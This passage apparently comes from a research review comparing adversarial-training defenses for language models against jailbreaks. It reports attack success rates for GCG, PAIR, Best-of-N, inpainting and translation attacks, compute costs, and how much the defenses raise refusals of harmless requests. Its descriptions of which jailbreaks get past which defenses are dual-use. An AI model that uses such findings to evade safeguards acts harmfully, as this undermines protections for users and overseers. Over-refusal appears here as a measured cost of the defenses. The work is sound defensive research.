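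Hu and colleagues used LLaDA, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters, to generate 1,000 prompts for each harmful request in HarmBench's training set. Each prompt had to fit a reply that agrees to the request. They then sent the prompts to the model they planned to train, scored its answers with StrongREJECT and kept the 16 prompts per request that drew the most harmful answers. This left 1,600 prompts. (Elsewhere, the paper describes the filter as keeping the prompts that make the target reply most likely, which is a slightly different criterion.)

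DAT then applies CAT to these prompts. With y for the refusal and ŷ for the harmful reply, the loss is

$$L_{\text{DAT}}=\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim D_{\text{harm}},\;x\sim p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid\hat y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\big(\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta)-\log p_\theta(y\mid E(x)+\delta)\big)\Big]+\lambda L_{\text{KL}}$$

The terms inside the maximum are CAT's away and towards terms without their weights, and L_KL is the KL penalty. The new part is that x comes from the diffusion model's distribution p_diff.

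Hu and colleagues chose diffusion prompts because they expected these to exploit weaknesses that many models share. Language models learn from much of the same text, so a prompt that naturally precedes a harmful reply should work on more than one of them, whereas a GCG suffix usually exploits the quirks of one model. Diffusion prompts that were made to attack Llama 3 8B transferred to five other models much better than GCG or Best-of-N prompts did. They were also more varied, with an average cosine similarity of 0.178 between their sentence embeddings, the lowest of the three methods.

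### What the theorem guarantees

Hu and colleagues support DAT with a theorem about the risk on generated prompts, R_diff. It has the same definition as the population risk, except that the prompts for each harmful reply come from the diffusion model. The theorem states that

$$|R_{\text{pop}}(\theta)-R_{\text{diff}}(\theta)|\le 2M\eta$$

M is an upper limit on the size of the robust loss, and η is an upper limit on the total variation distance between the distributions of generated and natural prompts, averaged over harmful replies. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of prompts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The paper writes ε for η, but this ε is not the perturbation radius.

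The proof starts with a single harmful reply. If a loss always lies between −M and M, its averages under two distributions differ by at most 2M times the distance between the distributions. Averaging this bound over all harmful replies gives the theorem. With M = 5 and η = 0.1, for example, the two risks differ by at most 1.

The guarantee is hard to apply to the models that Hu and colleagues trained. They did not measure η, and their loss has no limit M because the logarithm of a probability can fall indefinitely. They note that clipping the loss would impose one, but in training they removed even the cut-offs that CAT uses.

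The filter is a bigger problem. It keeps only 16 of every 1,000 prompts, and restricting a distribution to 1.6% of its probability mass gives a total variation distance of 0.984 from the original. So if the distribution of LLaDA's prompts is close to that of natural prompts, the distribution of filtered prompts can't be. For the filtered prompts, the bound would be close to 2M, the largest possible difference, and would therefore rule out almost nothing.

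Filtering may still be sensible, because the population risk is an average and attackers don't choose prompts at random. They look for the rare prompts that work, and the filter selects the same kind. But this argument for DAT is different from the one based on the theorem.

### DAT's results and ablations

The next table shows success rates on 100 JailbreakBench requests. The MixAT models are the published versions trained with GCG suffixes. "Diffusion prompts only" is a version of DAT without perturbations. The last column gives the possible range of the worst-case rate without inpainting, calculated from the other rates.

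| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Plain request | Inpainting | Worst case | Without inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 13–17% |
| Llama 3 8B, MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% | 4–10% |
| Llama 3 8B, diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% | 88% |
| Llama 3 8B, DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% | 8–18% |
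| Qwen2.5 14B, CAT | 9% | 14% | 11% | 0% | 92% | 93% | 14–34% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, MixAT with GCG | 5% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 75% | 5–7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, DAT | 5% | 0% | 2% | 1% | 14% | 18% | 5–8% |

DAT's worst-case rate was far lower than that of MixAT with GCG on both Llama 3 (36% against 77%) and Qwen (18% against 75%). These gaps are much too large to be explained by which 100 requests were chosen.

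A model trained on the diffusion prompts without perturbations resisted inpainting at least as well as DAT did. However, Best-of-N, which randomly alters the text of a request, succeeded on 88% of requests against that model and none against DAT. DAT's protection against these alterations therefore came mainly from the perturbations. The diffusion prompts alone helped somewhat against PAIR, reducing its success rate from 30% on the original model to 13%, the same as with CAT.

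A second experiment varied the number of diffusion prompts per request. Inpainting's success rate on Llama 3 fell from 54% with one prompt to 22% with 16. The rate with 16 prompts was 32% in the main results, so other settings evidently matter too. The models in this experiment answered slightly fewer harmless requests than the main DAT model.

The quality of the prompts mattered more than their number. Hu and colleagues trained one model on the 16 highest-scoring prompts per request and another on the 16 lowest-scoring, and compared them when both were equally willing to answer harmless requests. Inpainting succeeded 22% of the time against the model trained on high-scoring prompts and 61% against the one trained on low-scoring prompts. The latter was also more vulnerable than the model trained on a single good prompt per request.

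Hu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the prompts must faithfully represent the harmful part of natural language. But the low-scoring prompts came from the same diffusion model and the same targets, so the theorem gives no reason to discard them. The result fits the simpler explanation that training works best on prompts that currently break the model.

### Overlap between training and test attacks

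DAT trains on inpainting prompts, and its lead over MixAT comes almost entirely from the inpainting attack. Without that attack, the worst-case rate on Llama 3 is between 8% and 18% for DAT and between 4% and 10% for MixAT with GCG. On Qwen, the ranges are almost the same. Excluding inpainting also leaves DAT with no clear advantage over CAT on Llama 3. On Qwen, DAT still leads CAT by at least six points, but it used twice as many inner steps.

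The test requests came from a different benchmark than the training requests, so a DAT model had to refuse prompts it had never seen. Inpainting is also a serious threat, since its prompts transfer between models and it broke every other defence in the comparison. DAT lowered its success rate from 88% to 32%, which is a real improvement. But the claim that DAT closes the gap between training prompts and natural language needs evidence from prompts from another source. Hu and colleagues did not test DAT on past-tense or translated requests, although they use both to introduce the problem.

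Work on images tests the same idea more cleanly. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers on pictures from a diffusion model. Accuracy under attack on the CIFAR-10 benchmark rose to 70.69%, 4.58 points above the previous best. The benchmark's test pictures are real photographs, so the classifiers had to generalise from generated images to real ones.

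MixAT's tests also overlap with its training, because PAP supplies the training paraphrases and is one of the test attacks. Removing PAP from the tests makes little difference to the results (second and third columns below). It is harder to say whether TAP and PAIR overlap with the training, because they too have a language model reword the request, so the last two columns leave out all three attacks. The table gives a range where the published rates don't determine the exact figure.

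| Model | CAT, without PAP | MixAT, without PAP | CAT, without PAP, TAP and PAIR | MixAT, without PAP, TAP and PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 55–67.5% | 15% | 12.5% | 15% |
| Llama 3 8B | 70–82.5% | 25% | 7.5–12.5% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75–82.5% | 12.5% | 20–27.5% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | 80–95% | 45–52.5% | 37.5–80% | 40–52.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 72.5–92.5% | 15% | 5–10% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 65–82.5% | 7.5% | 12.5% | 7.5% |

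Against the remaining attacks, MixAT has no consistent advantage over CAT. It is clearly better on Llama 3.1 and worse on Llama 3, and the two differ by only one request on Zephyr. MixAT therefore helps mostly against attacks that use a language model to reword requests. This protection extended from PAP to TAP and PAIR, the attacks that CAT handled worst. It extended much less to inpainting, which still succeeded on at least 75% of requests against the MixAT models that Hu and colleagues tested.

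*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of the training prompts more directly, although without continuous perturbations. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B twice with the same procedure, changing only the source of the adversarial prompts. One set came from PAIR, and the other came from an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning without any jailbreak examples. The attacker earned a high reward only if the target did not refuse the rewritten request and its answer served the purpose of the original.

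They then measured how harmful the answers were under five attacks. Training on PAIR's prompts lowered the average StrongREJECT score by 28.6%, while training on the attacker model's prompts lowered it by 43.2%. The model trained on PAIR's prompts did well against PAIR but much worse against AutoDAN, TAP and PAP. The choice of training prompts therefore affects how well the protection extends to other attacks, and a defence can look stronger than it is if researchers test it only on the kind of attack used in training.

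One of the five attacks translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Guarani. Training on the attacker model's English prompts did not reliably help against it. On one benchmark, the average harmfulness score fell from 0.091 to 0.079. On JailbreakBench, it rose from 0.040 to 0.115, and the share of translated requests the model refused fell from 92% to 77%. The scores are low on a scale from 0 to 1, and the experiment used only one base model. Still, the results suggest that training on even a varied set of English prompts may not protect a model against requests in other languages.

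## How many steps are needed and what they cost

The compute needed for continuous adversarial training depends mainly on how many inner steps are used to find each perturbation and how many outer steps are used to update the weights. Researchers haven't settled on a value for either. Most runs use about ten inner steps, but the number of weight updates ranges from 100 to 2,000. Published estimates suggest that R2D2 needs ten to several hundred times as much compute.

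### Ten inner steps or one

Each inner step takes one forward and one backward pass, so CAT and CAPO need 20 passes to find a perturbation in ten steps. R2D2 runs only five GCG steps each time it improves a suffix, but Xhonneux and colleagues count 513 forward passes and one backward pass per step. That makes 2,570 passes in all, 128.5 times as many as CAT needs.

The inner steps still account for much of the training compute. For each harmful request, CAPO makes ten forward and ten backward passes to find the perturbation, and two of each to compute the loss, one for the refusal and one for the harmful reply. Using a single inner step would reduce the total from twelve of each to three, or by 75%. It would reduce CAT's total by just under half, because seven-eighths of each batch is ordinary conversations that need no perturbation.

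Xhonneux and colleagues tried a single step with CAPO on Gemma 2B. They made the step as large as the radius, so that it reached the edge of the permitted ball, and left the other settings unchanged. The table compares this model with their ten-step model. ARC-Challenge is the harder counterpart of ARC-Easy, the school science test.

| Change from the original Gemma 2B, in points | Ten inner steps | One inner step |
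|---|---|---|
| GCG success rate | −52.5 | −62.5 |
| MMLU | −1.4 | −2.5 |
| ARC-Easy | −2.6 | −4.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | −4.4 | −5.0 |

The one-step model resisted GCG at least as well as the ten-step model, but lost slightly more of its general ability. GCG's success rates on the two models differ by only four requests out of 40, which may be due to chance. A single large step always reaches the edge of the ball, while ten small steps may not, so the one-step model may have trained on larger perturbations. That would explain both differences.

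Wong, Rice and Kolter showed in *Fast is Better than Free* (2020) that training image classifiers with one-step attacks can work well but can also fail suddenly. In this failure, known as catastrophic overfitting, the network still resists the one-step attack but loses nearly all its robustness to attacks with several steps. It happens when the loss becomes so uneven around an input that the gradient there no longer predicts the effect of a large step. An attack with several steps still finds the weakness because it recomputes the gradient at each step.

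GCG takes hundreds of steps, so its low success rate suggests that the Gemma model did not fail in this way. A more direct test would attack the model's embeddings in many steps within the training radius, but Xhonneux and colleagues report only GCG for the one-step model. They call the experiment preliminary and left out the other attacks to save computation. One run on a 2-billion-parameter model can't show whether one step is enough for larger models, or to resist attacks such as PAIR that reword the request. MixAT kept CAT's ten steps.

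### Counting the weight updates

The number of weight updates is a poor measure of how much adversarial training a model receives, because the methods put different numbers of harmful requests in each batch. The table gives the approximate number of harmful examples in a full run, counting repeats. R2D2 has two rows because two published descriptions of its schedule differ.

| Method | Weight updates | Harmful requests per update | Harmful examples in the run |
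|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2, according to Mazeika and colleagues | 500 | 8 | 4,000 |
| R2D2, according to Xhonneux and colleagues | 2,000 | 32 | 64,000 |
| CAT | 780 | 8 | 6,240 |
| CAPO | 360 | 64 | 23,040 |
| MixAT | 300 | 8 | 2,400 |

CAPO makes fewer than half as many updates as CAT but trains on almost four times as many harmful examples, because it uses no ordinary conversations. It makes 20 passes through its data, compared with five for CAT. Xhonneux and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with CAT for two passes instead of five, so that model received about 310 updates rather than 780.

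LAT has the shortest schedule, with 100 updates in the jailbreak runs Dékány and colleagues did for *MIXAT*. But LAT perturbs several layers at once, and other experiments with it used 500 or 1,024 updates. R2D2's training also had to cover how to hold a conversation, because Mazeika and colleagues started from the base version of Mistral 7B, which had no chat training. CAT and MixAT started from finished chat models.

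Changing only the length of training is a better test of how many updates CAT needs. MixAT without its paraphrases is CAT on a shorter schedule, with two passes through the data. On Zephyr 7B, the worst-case attack success rate was 75% with this shorter schedule and 67.5% with the full one. The difference is three requests out of 40, and results from repeated attacks on a single CAT model varied by much more. GCG succeeded 12.5% of the time against both versions, and the short version scored 1.7 points higher on MMLU and 3.3 points higher on ARC-Easy.

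The model trained on the longer schedule resisted attacks better on a second set of 40 harmful requests, taken from XSTest. Direct requests, PAP, TAP and PAIR together succeeded on 29 of the 40 requests (72.5%) with the short schedule and 20 (50%) with the full one. The extra training may help against rewording, though each schedule had only one training run. Longer training does not explain MixAT's much lower worst-case rates, because MixAT also used the short schedule.

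### Refreshing the attacks

Computing every perturbation in advance would simplify training, but the attacks would then target the original model instead of the current one. Dékány and colleagues tested this with a static version of MixAT, generating all the adversarial examples on the original model. PAP paraphrases don't depend on the target model's answers, so the static and standard versions should differ mainly in their perturbations.

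| Attack | Zephyr 7B: refreshed | Zephyr 7B: static | Llama 3 8B: refreshed | Llama 3 8B: static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 0% | 2.5% | 0% | 12.5% |
| PAP | 0% | 7.5% | 0% | 12.5% |
| TAP | 0% | 5% | 2.5% | 22.5% |
| PAIR | 0% | 20% | 2.5% | 30% |
| AutoDAN | 0% | 2.5% | 0% | 5% |
| GCG | 12.5% | 10% | 22.5% | 40% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 5% | 7.5% | 0% | 25% |
| Worst case | 15% | 25% | 25% | 55% |

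The paper's text gives slightly different worst-case rates, which rise from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3. On Llama 3, static attacks left the model more vulnerable to all seven kinds of prompt, and the worst-case gap of 11 or 12 requests is hard to explain by chance. The evidence from Zephyr is weaker because the gap is only four or five requests.

One would expect this if precomputed attacks go out of date as the weights change. Static perturbations were still better than none. Paraphrases alone left Zephyr with a worst-case rate of 77.5% and Llama 3 with 70%, both higher than with static perturbations.

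Static attacks, which store each perturbation and reuse it, would also save little computation in such a short run. MixAT goes through its data only twice, so reuse would save at most half of the inner steps.

### Where the figure of 299 comes from

Xhonneux and colleagues report that their methods need at least 299 times less computation than R2D2. They reached this figure by counting passes through the model. Suppose each update uses u ordinary conversations and h harmful requests, with k inner steps per request, and training lasts T updates. The total number of forward and backward passes for CAT is

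$$P_{\text{CAT}}=2\,(u+2h+hk)\,T$$

In each update, an ordinary conversation takes one forward and one backward pass. A harmful request takes two of each for the loss and one of each for every inner step of the attack. With 54 conversations, 8 harmful requests and 10 inner steps, an update takes 54 + 8 × (2 + 10) = 150 passes in each direction, so 780 updates take 2 × 150 × 780 = 234,000 passes. (The batches actually contained 56 conversations, which makes almost no difference.) CAPO uses 64 harmful requests per update and no conversations, which comes to 64 × (2 + 10) = 768 passes in each direction, so its 360 updates take 2 × 768 × 360 = 552,960 passes.

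For R2D2, each of the k GCG steps takes 513 forward passes and one backward pass:

$$P_{\text{R2D2}}=\big[(u+2h+513\,hk)+(u+2h+hk)\big]\,T$$

Xhonneux and colleagues took R2D2's batch size of 224 conversations and 32 harmful requests per update from its public code. With five GCG steps and 2,000 updates, R2D2 needs 165,632,000 passes in total. This is 299 times CAPO's total and 708 times CAT's, so the published figure of 299 understates how many fewer passes CAT needs.

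However, the schedule in Mazeika and colleagues' own paper is much smaller, with 500 updates and eight harmful requests per update. The same formula then gives about 10.5 million passes, which is 45 times CAT's total and 19 times CAPO's. This is roughly a sixteenth of the other schedule's total because there are a quarter as many updates and a quarter as many requests per update.

R2D2's reported training time does not show which schedule is right. Mazeika and colleagues report that a GCG search takes 20 minutes on one A100. If that covers the usual 500 steps, each step takes 2.4 seconds, and the suffix searches would take about 13 A100-hours with the smaller schedule and 213 with the larger one. The whole training run took 128 A100-hours, which is between the two.

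The count also gives forward and backward passes equal weight, although a backward pass usually takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. Because nearly all of R2D2's passes are forward, counting each backward pass double would lower the ratio from 708 to about 474 for CAT, and from 299 to about 201 for CAPO.

Xhonneux and colleagues timed a single weight update of Mistral 7B on one A100 at 1,567.8 seconds for R2D2 and 3.2 seconds each for CAT and CAPO. CAPO needs about five times as many passes per update as CAT, so the identical times can't both have been measured with the batches used in training. At 3.2 seconds per update, a full CAT run would take 42 minutes, but Dékány and colleagues needed 6 hours and 40 minutes on two A100s to train Zephyr, a model of the same size, for 760 updates.

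| Basis of comparison | R2D2's cost relative to CAT | R2D2's cost relative to CAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Passes, with 2,000 updates and 32 requests each | 708 times | 299 times |
| Passes, with 500 updates and 8 requests each | 45 times | 19 times |
| Time for one weight update | 490 times | 490 times |
| Processor-hours for a full run | 9.6 times | – |

The last row compares the 128 A100-hours reported for R2D2 with the 13.3 that Dékány and colleagues measured for CAT. It is the best guide to how much compute a developer would need, because it covers complete runs on the same type of processor. It isn't a controlled comparison either, since different teams ran different code, and the speed of a pass depends on text length and on how many inputs the processor handles at once. CAT needs less compute by every estimate, but the reduction in practice may be closer to tenfold than to several hundredfold.

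### Time, memory and money

Dékány and colleagues published the most detailed cost figures. They used 40-gigabyte A100 GPUs and the newer, faster H200. Their prices work out to about $1.50 an hour for an A100 and $5 for an H200. The R2D2 row uses the training time that Mazeika and colleagues reported.

| Model and training | Processors | Time | Total memory | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, R2D2 | 8 A100 | 16 h | – | $192.00 |
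| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 2 A100 | 6 h 40 min | 47 GB | $20.00 |
| Zephyr 7B, LAT | 1 H200 | 1 h 40 min | 72 GB | $8.30 |
| Zephyr 7B, MixAT | 2 A100 | 4 h | 47 GB | $11.20 |
| Zephyr 7B, MixAT | 1 H200 | 2 h 5 min | 52 GB | $10.60 |
| Zephyr 7B, MixAT with GCG | 1 H200 | 16 h | 52 GB | $80.20 |
| Llama 3 8B, CAT | 3 A100 | 7 h 10 min | 57 GB | $32.30 |
| Llama 3 8B, LAT | 1 H200 | 1 h 25 min | 78 GB | $7.10 |
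| Llama 3 8B, MixAT | 3 A100 | 4 h 50 min | 57 GB | $21.90 |
| Llama 3 8B, MixAT | 1 H200 | 1 h 40 min | 56 GB | $8.30 |
| Llama 3 8B, MixAT with GCG | 1 H200 | 12 h 50 min | 60 GB | $64.20 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, CAT | 2 H200 | 5 h 40 min | 93 GB | $56.70 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, LAT | 1 H200 | 2 h 15 min | 112 GB | $11.30 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, MixAT | 2 H200 | 3 h | 99 GB | $30.20 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, MixAT with GCG | 2 H200 | 24 h 15 min | 120 GB | $242.70 |
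| Qwen2.5 32B, CAT | 2 H200 | 11 h 20 min | 151 GB | $113.30 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, MixAT | 2 H200 | 5 h 15 min | 198 GB | $52.70 |

MixAT costs less than CAT only because it makes fewer updates. On the same two A100s, an update of Zephyr took about 48 seconds with MixAT and 32 seconds with CAT. MixAT's paraphrases are longer than the original requests, which probably explains most of the difference. Generating the paraphrases added less than a dollar per run. A developer could save about as much by running CAT on the short schedule.

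The choice of processor can affect the cost as much as the choice of method. Training Llama 3 with MixAT cost $21.90 on three A100s and $8.30 on one H200. LAT's low prices therefore aren't comparable with CAT's prices on A100s. On a single H200, LAT cost $1.20 less than MixAT for Llama 3 and $2.30 less for Zephyr.

In practice, the perturbations add less training time than the number of inner steps suggests. Dékány and colleagues also trained each model on paraphrases without perturbations, using the same processors and number of updates. Adding the perturbations increased training time by 20% on Qwen2.5 14B, 32% on Llama 3, 41% on Zephyr and 75% on Qwen2.5 32B. Xhonneux and colleagues had said that ten inner steps make training about ten times longer, but that estimate can't hold when most of each batch consists of ordinary conversations.

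Adding GCG suffixes made training about eight times longer on all three models, although only a tenth of the adversarial examples had a suffix. It lowered the worst-case success rate by three or four requests out of 40 on each model. Dékány and colleagues consider the extra training time too long in practice.

#### How the models fit in memory

The costs are low partly because neither team updated the model's full weights. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. If W₀ is one of the model's weight matrices, the trained version is

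$$W=W_0+AB$$

where A is a tall, narrow matrix and B a short, wide one. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. If A has 16 columns and B has 16 rows, they contain about 131,000 between them, or 0.8% as many. The program needs to store gradients and the optimiser's records only for these.

Both teams also quantised the frozen weights to 4 bits, which shrinks a 32-billion-parameter model from about 64 gigabytes to 16. Most of the 151 to 198 gigabytes used in training must therefore hold other data, mainly the intermediate results needed for the backward passes. The table's figures don't apply to training all the weights at full precision, which would take considerably more memory.

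#### Testing costs more than training

For a small model, a proper test can take more GPU time than the adversarial training. Dékány and colleagues estimated that a GCG attack on 240 requests takes six days on an A100, almost 11 times the 13.3 A100-hours needed to train Zephyr with CAT. At that rate, an attack on 40 requests would take 24 hours.

Developing a method also takes many runs. Xhonneux and colleagues used at least 1,904 processor-hours for all their experiments, and said that a more thorough search for good settings might have given better results. At the speed Dékány and colleagues measured, that is enough for about 140 CAT runs on Zephyr. A price of $20 per run is therefore a fair estimate only for a developer who already has good settings.

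### Cheaper edits and cheaper attacks

In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He and colleagues tried to reduce the computation within each training step. They used LAT to train text classifiers and tested them against adversarial suffixes. They estimated that eight inner steps account for about two-thirds of LAT's computation. Updating the model's weights is the other large part, and they reduced the computation for both.

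To make the updates cheaper, they left the model's weights alone and trained a small edit to its activations at one layer. The technique is called representation fine-tuning (ReFT). It changes an activation vector h as follows:

$$\Phi(h)=h+R^\top(Wh+b-Rh)$$

R contains a few perpendicular directions, each of length 1, and Rh measures how far h extends along each of them. The edit replaces these components with new values, Wh + b, which training determines, and leaves the rest of h unchanged. Suppose R has one direction, (0.6, 0.8), and h is (2, 1). The component along that direction is 2. If Wh + b is 0.5, the edit subtracts 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) and gives (1.1, −0.2), whose component is 0.5. ReFAT's removal of the refusal direction is the special case where the new value is always zero. In LAT with this edit, the trainable numbers amount to only 0.0118% of the model's parameters.

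The difficulty is deciding which tokens to edit. ReFT often changes only the last token's vector, because a classifier reads its answer from there. But an adversarial suffix covers several tokens, and in the next layer the attention mechanism mixes their vectors into the last one. He and colleagues prove a lower limit on the damage that gets through. If the suffix has k tokens and ends at position T, the attention output o at that position changes by at least

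$$\lVert\hat o_T-o_T\rVert\;\ge\;\Big\lVert\sum_{t=T-k+1}^{T-1}\alpha_{T,t}\,W_V\Delta_t\Big\rVert-\mathcal E_{\text{attn}}-\mathcal E_T$$

Here Δₜ is the attack's shift of token t, α is the last token's attention to token t, and W_V is the matrix that transforms vectors before attention mixes them. The sum is the damage from the unedited tokens. The two error terms cover changes in the attention and imperfect correction of the last token.

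Suppose each vector is a single number and W_V is 1. If two unedited tokens each shift by 1 and have attention weights of 0.3 and 0.2, they contribute 0.5 to the change in the output. If the errors add up to 0.1, the output changes by at least 0.4. If they add up to more than 0.5, the lower bound is negative, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any change. The proof therefore shows only that editing the last token alone can fail. In the paper's experiments, sharing one edit across all the tokens in a window at the end of the text made the classifiers much more robust.

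To make the attacks cheaper, He and colleagues computed them on a pruned copy of the model and then applied the perturbation to the full model. They pruned neurons from the copy's feed-forward blocks, which contain about two-thirds of a typical model's parameters. Removing neurons carelessly produced attacks that worked poorly on the full model, so they scored each neuron first:

$$s_{l,j}=\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_t\left|a_{t,j}^{(l)}\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a_{t,j}^{(l)}}\right|$$

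The score of neuron j in layer l is its activation a times the gradient of the loss ℓ with respect to that activation, summed over the tokens of a small set of examples. Each product estimates how much the loss would change if the neuron were switched off. An activation of 2 with a gradient of 0.1 adds 0.2 to the score, while an activation of 0.01 with a gradient of 5 adds only 0.05. The copy keeps the neurons with the highest scores.

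Pruning a quarter of these neurons reduced the computation per training step by about 20%. Combining the pruning with the low-rank edits reduced it by an average of 29.6%, with a loss of robustness that He and colleagues call moderate.

CAT would probably gain less from this. The comparison was with a version of LAT that updates all the model's weights, which CAT already avoids by using LoRA. CAT's inner attack also applies to only an eighth of each batch. The pruned copy might still help a method like CAPO, whose batches are all adversarial. However, a perturbation that changes a classifier's label on the full model may not get a chat model to start a harmful reply. For CAT, halving the number of updates would save more than either technique, and the short-schedule results suggest that this may reduce robustness only slightly.

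### Larger models

The largest model in the cost figures above has 32 billion parameters. Xhonneux and colleagues trained models of up to 7 billion parameters and said they lacked the computing power for models of 70 billion or more. Dékány and colleagues found that the cost grows roughly in proportion to the model's size. Training with CAT cost $56.70 for Qwen2.5 14B and $113.30 for the 32-billion-parameter version on the same processors, so the price doubled while the size grew by a factor of 2.3. If this continued, training a 70-billion-parameter model would cost about $250 with CAT and $115 with MixAT.

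That is a rough extrapolation from a few models, but it suggests that a well-funded developer could afford a training run with these methods on a much larger model. Developers can't count on size alone to make a model robust. Mazeika and colleagues compared models from 7 to 70 billion parameters in six families and found no correlation between size and robustness within a family. Those were ordinary chat models, so the comparison doesn't show whether adversarial training works better or worse on larger models. MixAT had its lowest worst-case rate, 7.5%, on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, so its protection had not weakened at that size.

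## The price in refusals and general ability

CAT usually lowers a model's scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests by only a few points, but it can halve the share of harmless requests that the model answers when those requests sound harmful. It also lowers scores for open-ended chat, by amounts that vary widely between papers.

### Knowledge and chat scores

Xhonneux and colleagues measured general ability with three multiple-choice tests and MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions whose answers another language model rates from 1 to 10. The table gives the scores before and after training.

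| Model and training | MMLU | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 38.9% → 38.3% | 71.4% → 60.5% | 41.5% → 39.8% | 5.76 → 4.64 |
| Gemma 2B, CAPO | 38.9% → 37.5% | 71.4% → 68.8% | 41.5% → 37.1% | 5.76 → 4.58 |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 69.4% → 67.3% | 71.1% → 68.2% | 50.5% → 46.5% | 8.14 → 7.39 |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 69.4% → 67.2% | 71.1% → 71.6% | 50.5% → 45.2% | 8.14 → 7.53 |
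| Mistral 7B, CAT | 54.3% → 50.7% | 79.1% → 77.5% | 50.8% → 51.5% | 6.74 → 5.81 |
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 60.3% → 56.7% | 80.2% → 74.2% | 52.5% → 48.5% | 7.28 → 5.51 |
| Llama 2 7B, CAT | 43.2% → 43.0% | 66.0% → 65.6% | 41.8% → 40.0% | 6.27 → 6.04 |

(The paper prints the MT-Bench scores for Llama 2 as 62.7 and 60.4, evidently out of 100.)

No model lost more than 3.6 points on MMLU, but this slightly understates the loss because random guessing would score 25%. Zephyr lost about 10% of its margin above guessing on MMLU and 28% of its margin above the minimum score of 1 on MT-Bench.

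The size of the MT-Bench loss is uncertain. For *MIXAT*, Dékány and colleagues tested the same published CAT version of Zephyr and found a fall from 61.4 to 55.5 out of 100, or 0.6 points on the ten-point scale. That is a third of the loss first reported. Repeated marking changed their scores by about half a point out of 100, so chance in the marking can't explain the difference between the two results. Fu and Wang found a far larger loss for Mistral, whose win rate fell from 91.0% to 15.8%. They trained their own version with different settings, so harsher training and a stricter test may both have contributed.

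Much of the loss in chat quality may come from the ordinary conversations in the training data rather than the adversarial examples. Dékány and colleagues also trained models on paraphrased harmful requests without perturbations. On Qwen2.5 14B, this lowered the MT-Bench score from 85.3 to 71.8, the same score as with CAT. On Qwen2.5 32B, the score fell from 85.4 to 71.6, compared with 72.4 for CAT. Both kinds of training used a cross-entropy loss on answers from UltraChat200k, and those answers may be worse than the models' own.

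Dékány and colleagues retrained LAT models with a KL penalty, which preserves the model's own answers, and these models lost much less. Llama 3 8B fell from 73.3 to 72.2, and Qwen2.5 14B scored 82.6. On Zephyr, LAT scored 62.1 with the KL penalty and 54.4 with cross-entropy. These comparisons are imperfect because LAT trained for fewer steps and the Zephyr model with the KL penalty was hardly robust. But Hu and colleagues used the KL penalty in their version of CAT, and Llama 3's MMLU score barely changed, from 63.8% to 63.7%. They did not report MT-Bench scores.

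### Harmless requests that sound harmful

XSTest checks whether a model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote the Harmless set, which contains 40 simple requests in the same grammatical style as those in HarmBench. The table gives the share of requests that each model answered in the tests by Dékány and colleagues.

| Model | XSTest: original | XSTest: paraphrases only | XSTest: CAT | XSTest: MixAT | Harmless: CAT | Harmless: MixAT |
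|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 98.8% | 94.0% | 50.0% | 74.0% | 95% | 97.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98.0% | 84.4% | 48.4% | 40.0% | 65% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.4% | 92.4% | 73.2% | 59.2% | 90% | 92.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 99.2% | 85.2% | 68.8% | 55.2% | 90% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.2% | 71.6% | 52.4% | 40.4% | 92.5% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 98.8% | 92.0% | 42.0% | 47.2% | 92.5% | 90% |

CAT roughly halved compliance on four of the six models. Training on paraphrases alone reduced it much less, so the perturbations seem to cause most of the extra refusals, though they seem to cause little of the loss on MT-Bench. XSTest's prompts were chosen to be difficult, so a score of 50% doesn't mean the model refuses half of ordinary users' requests.

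MixAT compares better with CAT on Zephyr than on most of the other models. It answered fewer XSTest requests than CAT on four of the six models and had a lower MT-Bench score on five. The largest MT-Bench gap was on Llama 3, where MixAT scored 55.6 and CAT scored 65.7. MixAT is more robust than CAT, but on most models it is somewhat less useful.

The Zephyr result also varies with the random seed. Dékány and colleagues trained MixAT three times with different seeds, and the models answered 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8% of the XSTest requests. Their average scores on the three multiple-choice tests differed by only 0.6 points. Refusal rates can therefore vary greatly between training runs that score almost the same on knowledge tests, and a gap of ten or fifteen points between two methods with one run each is weak evidence that one method causes more refusals than the other.

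#### Why the Harmless set misses the problem

The 40 requests in the Harmless set are for things like a story about a lost puppy, an explanation of photosynthesis or a recipe for chocolate cake. They are phrased as commands, like the requests in HarmBench ("Tell me", "Give me detailed instructions"), but share hardly any of HarmBench's vocabulary. One is about how to kill a Linux process, but almost none of the others contain a word that might suggest danger. The set can therefore be used to test whether a model refuses commands in general, but not whether it refuses because of words like "kill" or "attack".

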